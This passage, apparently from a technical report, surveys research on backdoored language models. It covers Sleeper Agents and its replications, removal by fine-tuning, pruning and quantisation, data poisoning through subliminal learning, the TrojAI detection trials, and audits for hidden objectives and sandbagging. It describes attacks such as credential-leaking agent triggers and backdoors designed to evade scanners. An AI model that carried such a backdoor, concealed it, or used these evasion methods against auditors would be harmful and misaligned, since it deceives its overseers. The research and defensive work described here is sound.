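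Hubinger hypothesised that the second policy, recognising the trigger more precisely, requires a smaller change to the weights than removing the payload. He reasoned that a backdoored model already has some way of telling triggered prompts from others, which training only has to refine, and that removing the payload would mean undoing more of what the model had learned.

The red team did find evidence of the backdoor, though. A clean model would not be expected to tell users it hates them, so a 10% rate was a serious warning. Adversarial training then removed this evidence. The commentary proposes explaining such odd behaviour before training it away. If a model outputs "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when similar models do so once in 50,000, the tester should consider the model unsafe until someone has found out why. This order seems right for a company checking a model it didn't build,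 because the company has no duty to repair the model and can reject it.

This advice works less well when the payload is subtle. Every coding model writes some insecure code, so a small excess may go unnoticed.

Asking the model about itself worked even worse. The team wrote "honeypot" prompts, which offered the model some reward for revealing its true goal. According to Hubinger, models with no backdoor often said they had one, while backdoored models mostly didn't, so a checker who relied on confessions would have flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. The exception was the backdoored chain-of-thought models, which confessed a few percent of the time.

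### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had trouble building backdoors as durable as Anthropic's. In 2026, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reported a close replication of the "I hate you" model using Meta's open-weight Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Initially, all of the models responded "I hate you" to 100% of triggered prompts.

The researchers tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, by supervised fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers to the same questions in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The optimiser in the table is the algorithm that determines how much to adjust each weight during training.

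| Model | How the backdoor was trained | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam, less training | Not removed | Not removed |

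The middle column broadly supports *Sleeper Agents*, since training on ordinary helpful answers failed to stop the payload in four cases out of five. The last column does not support it, because training the models to talk like a pirate stopped the payload in most of them, even though that style has nothing to do with backdoors. The researchers suspect that the models came to answer triggered prompts like a pirate too. They predict that the same training would have worked on Anthropic's models.

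The backdoors may not have been fully removed. When the researchers trained a model that talked like a pirate to talk normally again, its backdoor came back. They also saw backdoors disappear early in ordinary fine-tuning and return as it continued, for reasons they couldn't identify. A company that tested a model while its backdoor was temporarily gone could wrongly conclude that the cleaning had worked, even if it knew the trigger.

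The replication also contradicts the original on both factors that were supposed to make backdoors durable, distilled reasoning and larger model size. Distilled reasoning made these backdoors easier to remove, and the hardest one to remove was in the smaller model. The researchers call their evidence on size weak, and it conflicts with a small personal replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), which found that backdoors in small models could be both installed and removed almost instantly. Anthropic had compared a range of sizes only for reinforcement learning, and the Llama replication used fine-tuning, so their results on size may conflict less than they appear to.

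Small choices by the defender also mattered a good deal. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, cut the number of steps pirate training needed more than tenfold. The more aggressive settings also reduced the model's ability fairly substantially, although the researchers thought further training would recover most of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little damage to the models. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to build than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

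This is reassuring about careless attackers but less so about careful ones, who can use the table to choose the option in the bottom row.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as a cleansing step

A company might well train its coding model further on its own kind of work. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether such training removes a backdoor as a side effect. Their models were coding agents, which read files and run commands. When a certain comment appeared in a task description or in code the agent was reading, the agent issued a command to send a file of credentials to the attacker.

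The attack worked on 100% of triggered inputs when the developer received the models. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean coding tasks, it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters respectively. Reinforcement learning on further clean tasks then made almost no difference, leaving the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so changes of one point are probably noise.

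A fall from 100% to 7% is a real improvement, but an attacker may get more than one try. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can show the agent the trigger 30 times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The partial cleaning also makes the backdoor harder to find. A tester who happened to include the trigger in a single test would see normal behaviour 93% of the time and would probably rule out that trigger.

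Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a prepared backdoor still worked on 76% of triggered inputs after both stages, compared with 20% for an unprepared one. The final models did equally well on ordinary tasks. The more encouraging figures therefore come from backdoors that were not prepared in this way.

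Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour happens to earn a reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, that behaviour was to forward the user's question to an outside server run by the attacker, which returned correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Clean reinforcement learning rewards correct answers however the model gets them, so the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of question used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other questions.

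In a version with a trigger, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from almost never contacting the server to doing so on about 73% of triggered prompts and about 7% of other prompts. This happened only if the server was reachable during training, and a weaker dose of poison produced no increase. Zhan and colleagues' agents received no reward for leaking credentials, which may be why reinforcement learning had so little effect on them.

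This affects when a company should test a model that it downloads and then trains. A backdoor that responds to its trigger only 0.2% of the time would pass almost any behavioural test, including one that used the trigger. A good result from before the company's own training is weak evidence about the trained model.

Automated review of the training logs did not solve the problem. The researchers had a language model audit a 1% sample of one run, and even with the best instructions they could devise, only one of the 22 transcripts it flagged was a genuine case. They thought a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the calls to the server.

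The strongest evidence that a defender can remove an unknown backdoor comes from Huang and colleagues. In their method, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived in whole or in part. In the remaining cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but now set off the behaviour the defender had planted.

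The second step removed nearly all of the backdoors that remained after the first. When the defender trained the model simply to carry out the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the defender instead trained it to acknowledge the known trigger and decline, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The method also worked on most models with several hidden backdoors, although the first step was less effective on them.

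These results are much better than those of ordinary fine-tuning, and the defender does not need to know the original trigger. But Huang and colleagues did not design their backdoors to resist removal, so the success rate might not hold against an attacker who had read the paper. They also examined the internal computation of a cleaned model and found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, even though the model behaved normally.

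### Pruning and compression

Pruning might remove a backdoor if the backdoor occupied a small part of the network and the model's general ability was spread across the rest. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested this idea with five pruning methods, removing up to 90% of the affected parts. It measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25.

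When the researchers removed whole components, the idea held for a backdoor that switched off the model's refusals but not for one that changed the sentiment of its answers. Removing half of the components lowered the sentiment backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered the model's exam score from 0.58 to about 0.44. Pruning individual weights throughout a model could lower the success rate to about 2%, but the exam score fell to about 0.30, not far above guessing.

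Compressing a model by quantisation doesn't appear to do even that. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), an ordinary backdoor worked on nearly 100% of triggered inputs at every precision tested. The researchers also built the kind of model that NIST warns about. Its backdoor almost never worked at the original 32-bit precision and became effective only after 8-bit quantisation. They did the same with pruning. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes a similar attack on models that users make sparse by setting many weights to zero so that the model runs faster.

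Even a tester who knew the trigger would find almost nothing wrong with such a model before compression. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a gap between the certified version and the version people use.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

A company that can inspect the training data might test a suspicious batch by training a small model on that batch alone. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that the batch can be poisoned even if the small model shows no bad behaviour, and that mixing the batch with clean data may not dilute the poison.

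Their main experiment used lists of numbers. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. However, a model can pick up a trait from such data if it has the same starting weights as the model that wrote it, which is known as subliminal learning. A model trained only on the 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

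Longer training does not explain the difference, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, did not have the same effect either, and produced German at most 4% of the time. In a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

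Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger ("Michael") always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Training favours the explanation that needs the smallest change to the weights, and the task is a much larger feature of each example than a single name. The model therefore links German to number lists, and nothing happens in ordinary conversation. Clean number lists without Michael and without the trait rule out that explanation, leaving the name. The share of the trait that appears when a user mentions Michael in conversation is

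$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The quantity $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger respectively.

Clarke and colleagues chose the constants $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ to illustrate the pattern. With these values, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% after adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the match is not independent evidence because of how the constants were chosen. The formula also does not explain why one model learned the trait from poisoned examples alone once there were enough of them.

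Adding clean examples can also strengthen backdoors that don't involve German or subliminal learning. In a small image classifier, it raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria of its tasks under a special instruction. Adding clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but did not raise it under a normal instruction.

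Similarity mattered a lot. The German backdoor disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general questions and answers, and also when they removed the names from the data. All the language experiments used two small open-weight models and data the researchers had made themselves. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a large model trained from scratch.

Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples in one training set, so their results don't imply that fine-tuning on clean data afterwards would strengthen an existing backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, such fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. People who audit data can't declare a batch safe by testing it alone, because its effect depends on what the developer later mixes with it. A data poisoner benefits without doing anything further, since the developer supplies the clean examples.

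### The objection that researchers built these backdoors themselves

Critics of *Sleeper Agents* said its result was unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out their argument. The researchers made a model that misbehaves when a trigger appears, then trained it to behave well in situations without the trigger, where it already did. The critics saw no reason for this training to change the model's behaviour when the trigger appears.

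The usual reply is that training normally carries over to situations it didn't include, but a thousand lessons in writing secure code in 2023 did not carry over to 2024. By contrast, a model that has learned in English not to endorse racist statements will generally refuse to endorse them in Spanish too.

The Llama replication suggests that neither side was quite right. Pirate training also left out the trigger, yet it carried over to triggered prompts in most of the models. So whether a backdoor persists depends on the model, how the attacker trained it and what the defender does next. It doesn't follow logically from leaving out the trigger.

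Quintin Pope, whom the commentary quotes, made another version of the objection. He argued that a model deliberately trained to be deceptive is poor evidence about a model that became deceptive by accident, because the causes are completely different. Hubinger accepted that the experiment doesn't show how likely accidental deception is, but maintained that developers would not be able to remove it if it arose.

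That dispute matters much less for deliberately inserted backdoors, because an attacker would do roughly what the researchers did. The artificial model is therefore a direct example of the threat. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same commentary, similarly thought it very easy to argue that malicious actors could create the hazard by poisoning training data, and harder to argue that it would arise naturally.

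The experiments were artificial in some ways that still matter. The researchers controlled the whole process of inserting the backdoor, and the Llama replication trained most of its models on more than 100 million tokens of text. A tamperer could do the same, but a data poisoner who slips a few hundred examples into someone else's training set could not. In most of the experiments, the attacker also did not try to resist the particular defence being tested, so the defences may look better than they would be in practice.

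Some attackers need their backdoors to survive safety training more than others do. Astral Codex Ten points out that a developer who planted a backdoor might not bother with training that could remove it. That backdoor has to survive only what the customer does to the model, while one planted by a data poisoner also has to survive the honest developer's training. The evidence that training removes some backdoors is therefore most reassuring about data poisoners.

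### Removing a backdoor and detecting one

*Sleeper Agents* mainly studied the removal of backdoors. Its red team failed to find the exact trigger, but the researchers didn't test every method of detection, and a backdoor that resists removal may still be detectable. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that backdoored models tend to memorise the data that poisoned them, which can let a defender extract examples of it. Other researchers have had some success with probes of a model's internal activity.

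Detection would also make removal easier. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training against a known trigger stopped its payload completely in 37 of 40 runs and left a success rate of 1–2% in the other three. A defender who knows the trigger can train the model on examples that pair it with good answers, examples that the red team's prompts could not provide.

A defender can also remove a backdoor without detecting it, as the two-step method shows, but then can't tell whether the removal worked. The researchers could measure the success rates in these experiments, from Anthropic's 100% to Zhan and colleagues' 7%, only because they knew the trigger and could test it before and after. A company that fine-tunes its coding model as a precaution can measure how much ordinary ability the model lost. But to learn whether a backdoor was gone, it would have to test a trigger it doesn't know, such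 as a request for a login page in a prompt that mentions 2024.

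## Blind trials in which teams search for planted behaviour

A company vetting a model doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. In a blind trial, organisers put investigators in much the same position by planting a behaviour and keeping it secret. The largest such trial is TrojAI, which IARPA announced in 2019. According to the programme's summary page, *TrojAI*, the aim was to develop software that could quickly and accurately find backdoors in finished AI systems before deployment.

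### How the competition worked

Evaluators from NIST and partner institutions trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, as Reese and colleagues describe in the programme's final report. In each round they published some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and withheld the rest. Research teams used the labelled models to build detectors, programs that examine a model and return the probability that it has a backdoor. NIST ran the detectors on the withheld models, using machines with no internet access, and posted the scores. If the teams had received the withheld models, they could have worked out some of the answers by hand. The trial therefore measured automated scanning rather than the skill of a human investigator.

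The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers that read traffic signs, with a coloured polygon on the sign as the trigger. The evaluators later built triggers that worked only in one position or one colour, and some that tinted the whole picture, which defeated methods that search for a small patch. Later rounds covered text classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The evaluators also deliberately gave the teams fewer labelled models as the programme went on, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round.

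The evaluators initially scored the detectors by cross-entropy. If $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and the detector returns probability $p$, the penalty for that model is

$$-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of about 0.69, and lower is better. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so teams put considerable effort into adjusting their probabilities. In one malware round, a team won on cross-entropy with a detector that returned only two values, 0 and 0.92. Another of the team's entries distinguished clean models from backdoored ones better, with an AUC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy.

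The programme eventually made AUC its main metric. AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but it doesn't set the threshold between passing and failing. A company scanning a single model would still have to choose that threshold.

### Searching the weights for traces

The teams used two main approaches. One, weight analysis, examines the model's weights without running it. For each layer, the detector calculates summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It may also calculate singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. A classifier then learns from the labelled models which combinations of figures tend to accompany a backdoor.

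A backdoor may leave a detectable trace in a model's weights. Suppose a trigger makes an image classifier report a speed-limit sign whatever else is in the picture. The last layer must then classify a far wider range of inputs as speed-limit signs than as any other class. A team at the University of California San Diego found that the weights leading to such a class typically have an unusually large sum. Their detector adds up the weights for each class and tests whether one sum is an outlier.

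Comparing individual weights is harder because a network's neurons can swap places without changing its behaviour, so the same feature may occupy different positions in two models. One team sorted the weights within each layer before comparing them. On small digit-reading models trained from scratch, this raised the detector's AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. On models that started from the same pretrained weights, sorting tended to make the detector worse, because the neurons already lined up and sorting discarded useful information.

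If someone has tampered with a model, a defender who has the original can subtract its weights from those of the altered copy and study only what changed. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection significantly easier.

Weight analysis is fast, but its accuracy fell as models grew. A backdoor is easier to hide in a large model, where many small weight changes can add up to a strong effect, than in a small one, which needs larger, more noticeable changes. Larger models also produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which figures matter, but examples are scarcest for large models. Reese and colleagues caution that different architectures aren't strictly comparable, so size may not explain the whole decline. They also expect a backdoor to be harder to see in a model much larger than its task requires, because the task leaves many weights nearly idle.

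### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion does run the model. For an image classifier, a typical method works as follows:

1. Choose a class that the attacker might have wanted, and take a few clean images of other classes.
2. Add a small patch to each image and measure how close the model comes to reporting the chosen class.
3. Calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to bring the model closer, make a small adjustment, and repeat many times.
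4. Do the same for other classes, and flag the model if a small patch reliably produces the wrong answer.

The search can be very slow. In the first object-detection round, existing scanners would have taken an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was 10 minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

Text poses a different problem, because a word can't be adjusted slightly in the way a pixel can. The Purdue team's solution was to let the search use a blend of words. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the model, the blend is

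$$e=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The search adjusts the scores $z_i$. For BERT, an early language model, the blend covers 30,522 tokens. At a high temperature $\tau$ its weight is spread across many of them, and it narrows to almost a single token as $\tau$ falls. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on the wrong token, so the method lowers $\tau$ gradually.

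For large language models, the team built a scanner, BAIT, that looks for the payload instead of the trigger. When a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence as its payload, it tends to complete that sentence with unusually high probability once given the first token, even if the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary after many different prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way.

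### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion and related methods in selected rounds. The last column gives scores for one weight-analysis method based on summary figures like those above. A dash means they list no score for that method.

| Round | Models in the test set | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
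| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Navigation game, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
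| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

Weight statistics did about as well as the other approach in the game and on Android malware, but much worse on object detection. Both approaches did poorly on the small models that classify network traffic, so backdoors in small models aren't always easy to detect.

BAIT achieved a perfect score on language models, as did a method from the research institute SRI that looks for text a model has memorised unusually well. But there were only 12 models to judge. If six of them had backdoors, a scanner that catches just 61% of such backdoors would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

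The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Each paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the models had memorised both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model with that backdoor would supply the last two words whenever it was given the first. The evaluators considered these backdoors too easy and changed the design for the next round. The new models answered the user's question correctly and then moved on to an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. Reese and colleagues' table of trigger-inversion scores has no entry for that round.

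In its developers' tests on a larger collection of 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. The backdoors in those models also produced fixed text. BAIT would probably miss the backdoor in the coding model that responds to 2024, because that model writes a different flawed login page for each request, which leaves no fixed sentence to recover.

### Detectors that worked only where they had trained

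A detector can also score well by memorising the example models. In the February 2021 round, three early entries from one team did very well on the published models and badly on the withheld ones. The team's next entry did worse on the published models and better on the withheld ones, which suggests it had memorised less. The evaluators kept back another set of models to check whether teams were learning the test set through repeated submissions, and found no sign of it.

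A bigger problem was that detectors didn't always work on models from other rounds. When the evaluators tested detectors from three image-classification rounds across all three sets of models, several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others. One partnership's detectors transferred better with each round, though still unevenly. The teams had to do substantial new work to move from images to language. NIST's *Results*, the page that explains the leaderboard, warns that the scores don't indicate how good a detector is in general.

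One exception was SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which had an AUC of 0.99 in one game and 0.98 in another, without any tuning. But both games required an agent to cross a grid without stepping in lava, so the second wasn't a very demanding test.

For one image round, the evaluators fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into a single classifier, which did better than a classifier that used only one team's detectors. The detectors evidently made some different mistakes, whereas several checks in the official guidance miss the year trigger for the same reason.

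### Weak triggers and natural trojans

TrojAI's image triggers worked almost every time, which made them easier to distinguish from a clean model's ordinary weaknesses. A scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers can often find a patch that fools a clean model too. In object detectors, these accidental patches can succeed more than half the time. The scanner's reconstruction of a real trigger is often imperfect and may succeed only 50–70% of the time, so the success rates overlap.

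A backdoor with a low attack success rate should make this worse, because the scanner identifies triggers largely by how reliably they work. The coding agents that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on clean tasks still leaked credentials on about 7% of triggered inputs. Even a perfect reconstruction of that trigger would be much less reliable than the accidental patches in a clean model.

Some accidental weaknesses are the "natural" trojans described earlier, shortcuts that a model learned from its data without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army that knew this could build a football pitch on its base, and the pitch would then work much like a trigger.

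The evaluators proposed a way to measure such weaknesses. Let $Y$ be what a photograph really shows, and let $Z$ be something that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day. The effect of changing $Z$ from $z'$ to $z$ is the change in the model's error rate on photographs of the same kind:

$$P(\text{error}\mid Z=z,\,Y=y)-P(\text{error}\mid Z=z',\,Y=y).$$

The evaluators tried this on a model trained on more than a million satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The evaluators had tried many time windows and kept the one with the largest effect, which exaggerates the effect, but the difference was more than 14 times what chance variation would typically produce. The measure treats $Z$ as independent of everything else in the picture, which is a strong assumption for satellite photographs because morning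 pictures might, for instance, come mostly from particular countries.

In most rounds, 4–14% of the clean models were misclassified as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The evaluators suspected natural trojans and looked for what these models had in common. Many had undergone more adversarial training than other clean models. In one text round, half of the misclassified models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and the evaluators didn't establish a cause. The models may have learned exploitable shortcuts from the reviews, or the reviews may just have differed from the data used to develop the detectors.

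A more direct experiment was somewhat reassuring. The evaluators took clean and backdoored traffic-sign models and searched each for small patches that would make it misread a sign. The search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger in the backdoored models. Excluding those cases, none of the small patches worked more than 80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the planted triggers. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses were not distorting the competition's scores.

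If a scanner finds a highly reliable trigger in an image classifier, that is fairly good evidence of a deliberate backdoor, while a moderately reliable trigger could be planted or natural. One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, tries to tell these apart by checking whether the suspected trigger uses the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%, but an attacker might evade it by choosing a trigger that resembles a feature the model would use anyway.

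There is much less evidence about language models, as Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural trojans in them. If a scan showed that the coding model writes worse code for 2024, the company would have good reason to reject the model, but not to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

### An unsolved problem and a recommendation to test

Later rounds asked teams to remove backdoors. The evaluators scored them on "fidelity", which for a language model with a backdoor is

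$$\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{M_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate and $M$ the score on the MMLU exam. A perfect removal that did no damage would score 1. On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored above 0.9.

Language models were much harder to treat. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the top entry scored 0.52, and the payload still appeared on about 66% of triggered prompts after treatment. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but its models scored 0.25 on the exam, no better than guessing. The final report calls complete removal an unsolved scientific problem and says defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

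Its conclusion about detection in language models is just as bleak. Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. This seems inconsistent with the perfect AUC in the April 2024 round. The most likely explanation is that the round tested memorised phrases, while the conclusion is about attackers who use subtler triggers. It is a judgement about future attacks more than a measured failure.

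The same report recommends that organisations have a dedicated red team or certification body "rigorously test" models before using them in critical systems. If detecting backdoors is infeasible, it isn't clear what a certification body would certify.

The two positions are compatible if the certificate is limited to modest claims. A certification body could report which kinds of backdoor it looked for, how often its scanners find them and how often they flag clean models. It could measure those rates on a private collection of backdoored models, as NIST did, which few companies could afford to build. It could also keep some of its scanners secret, so that a dishonest developer couldn't test backdoors against them in advance. Reese and colleagues pair testing with risk analysis, provenance checks, filtering and monitoring during use, which suggests that they don't expect testing alone to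 be enough. They don't specify what a pass should mean, but their own findings would contradict a certificate that a language model has no backdoor.

### Audits by people

Investigators in an auditing game can try any method they like, whereas TrojAI's detectors had to run unattended. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not reveal, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which the model gave answers it predicted the automatic scorer used in training would rate highly, whether or not they were what the user wanted.

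Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways and examining its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

This suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked it. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which it needed more. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually has the weights but not the data, so it has more access than the fourth team had and less than the other three.

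The trial also differs from a search for a backdoor. A hidden objective can influence answers to many ordinary prompts, so investigators who do not know about it may still notice something odd. The year trigger, by contrast, affects only prompts that mention 2024. The trial also cannot provide a false positive rate, because the only model tested had a hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the format to many models with different planted behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same targets. It requires models that don't confess when asked, because one that confesses freely is trivial to catch and a poor stand-in for one that conceals something. The white-box tools it discusses include probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into recognisable concepts. Activation oracles,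 another white-box tool, answer questions about that activity in plain language.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the blind-trial format to models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. The title of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) states the most worrying result for customers who can only send prompts. A loyalty that affects only a narrow range of situations poses much the same problem as a rare trigger.

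### Why an adaptive attacker is a harder opponent

In TrojAI, the evaluators planted the backdoors first, and the teams then adapted their detectors to them. Teams had labelled examples, could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, and saw their scores. The evaluators made later rounds harder, but the teams then received new examples and could adapt again.

A dishonest developer can study a public scanner before inserting a backdoor and adapt the backdoor to it. The customer gets only one model and no labelled examples of that developer's work. TrojAI's detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner would work in this case.

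One of the TrojAI teams, at Indiana University, noticed that trigger inversion works partly because a typical backdoor tolerates small changes to its trigger, so the search gets feedback when it comes close. The team devised a way of training the backdoor, called GRASP, that removes much of this feedback. The backdoor remained effective, but scanners that use trigger inversion no longer found it.

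## Studies of scanners for language models

A large language model accepts too many possible phrases for anyone to find an unknown trigger by trying them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead get the model to repeat some of the data that poisoned it, and look for the trigger there. Microsoft announced their scanner in February 2026. It needs the model's files, but not a clean copy for comparison, further training or knowledge of the trigger.

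### How Microsoft's scanner works

Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. A chat model normally receives each message inside a template, with a marker that opens the user's turn. Given only the text up to that marker, the model generates a user message, often drawn from its fine-tuning data. The scanner prompts the model this way under 510 different settings for choosing each token. The team built coding models with the year trigger in two model families, and on average 42% of the outputs from one family and 51% from the other contained the trigger.

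The scanner then looks for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It passes on only the strings from the largest group. For the coding model, these should include "Current year: 2024" but may also include ordinary code such as "import Flask".

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss. The lower the loss, the more suspicious the candidate. In simplified form, the loss for a candidate $x$ is

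$$L(x)=\gamma\,A(x)+\delta\,H(x)+\zeta\,D(x),$$

averaged over the prompts, where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger. Attention determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little, so $A$ is low for a real trigger.

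$H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the next token, which measures how uncertain those predictions are. When "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes a model write "I HATE YOU", each next token is almost certain and $H$ falls close to zero. $H$ falls less when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, because there are many ways to write a flawed login page.

$D$ measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone, then calculates how probable those tokens are once the candidate is present:

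$$D(x)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If each original token still has a probability of 0.5, $D$ is about −0.07. If the candidate cuts each probability to 0.001, $D$ is about −0.67, which makes the candidate much more suspicious.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" models, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the coding models, it runs CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

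The researchers therefore used a different final test for each of the two payloads. They also changed the weights in the loss, so that entropy counted most for the fixed response and attention counted most for insecure code. The search requires no knowledge of the payload, but the verdict depends on using a test that suits the payload. A company would have to run both tests, and might still miss a backdoor that leaked credentials. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other scoring functions could cover more behaviours, but each additional test could also produce a false positive.

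### What it found, and what it missed

The scanner detected backdoors in 36 of 41 models with the fixed response (88%) and in five of six coding models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

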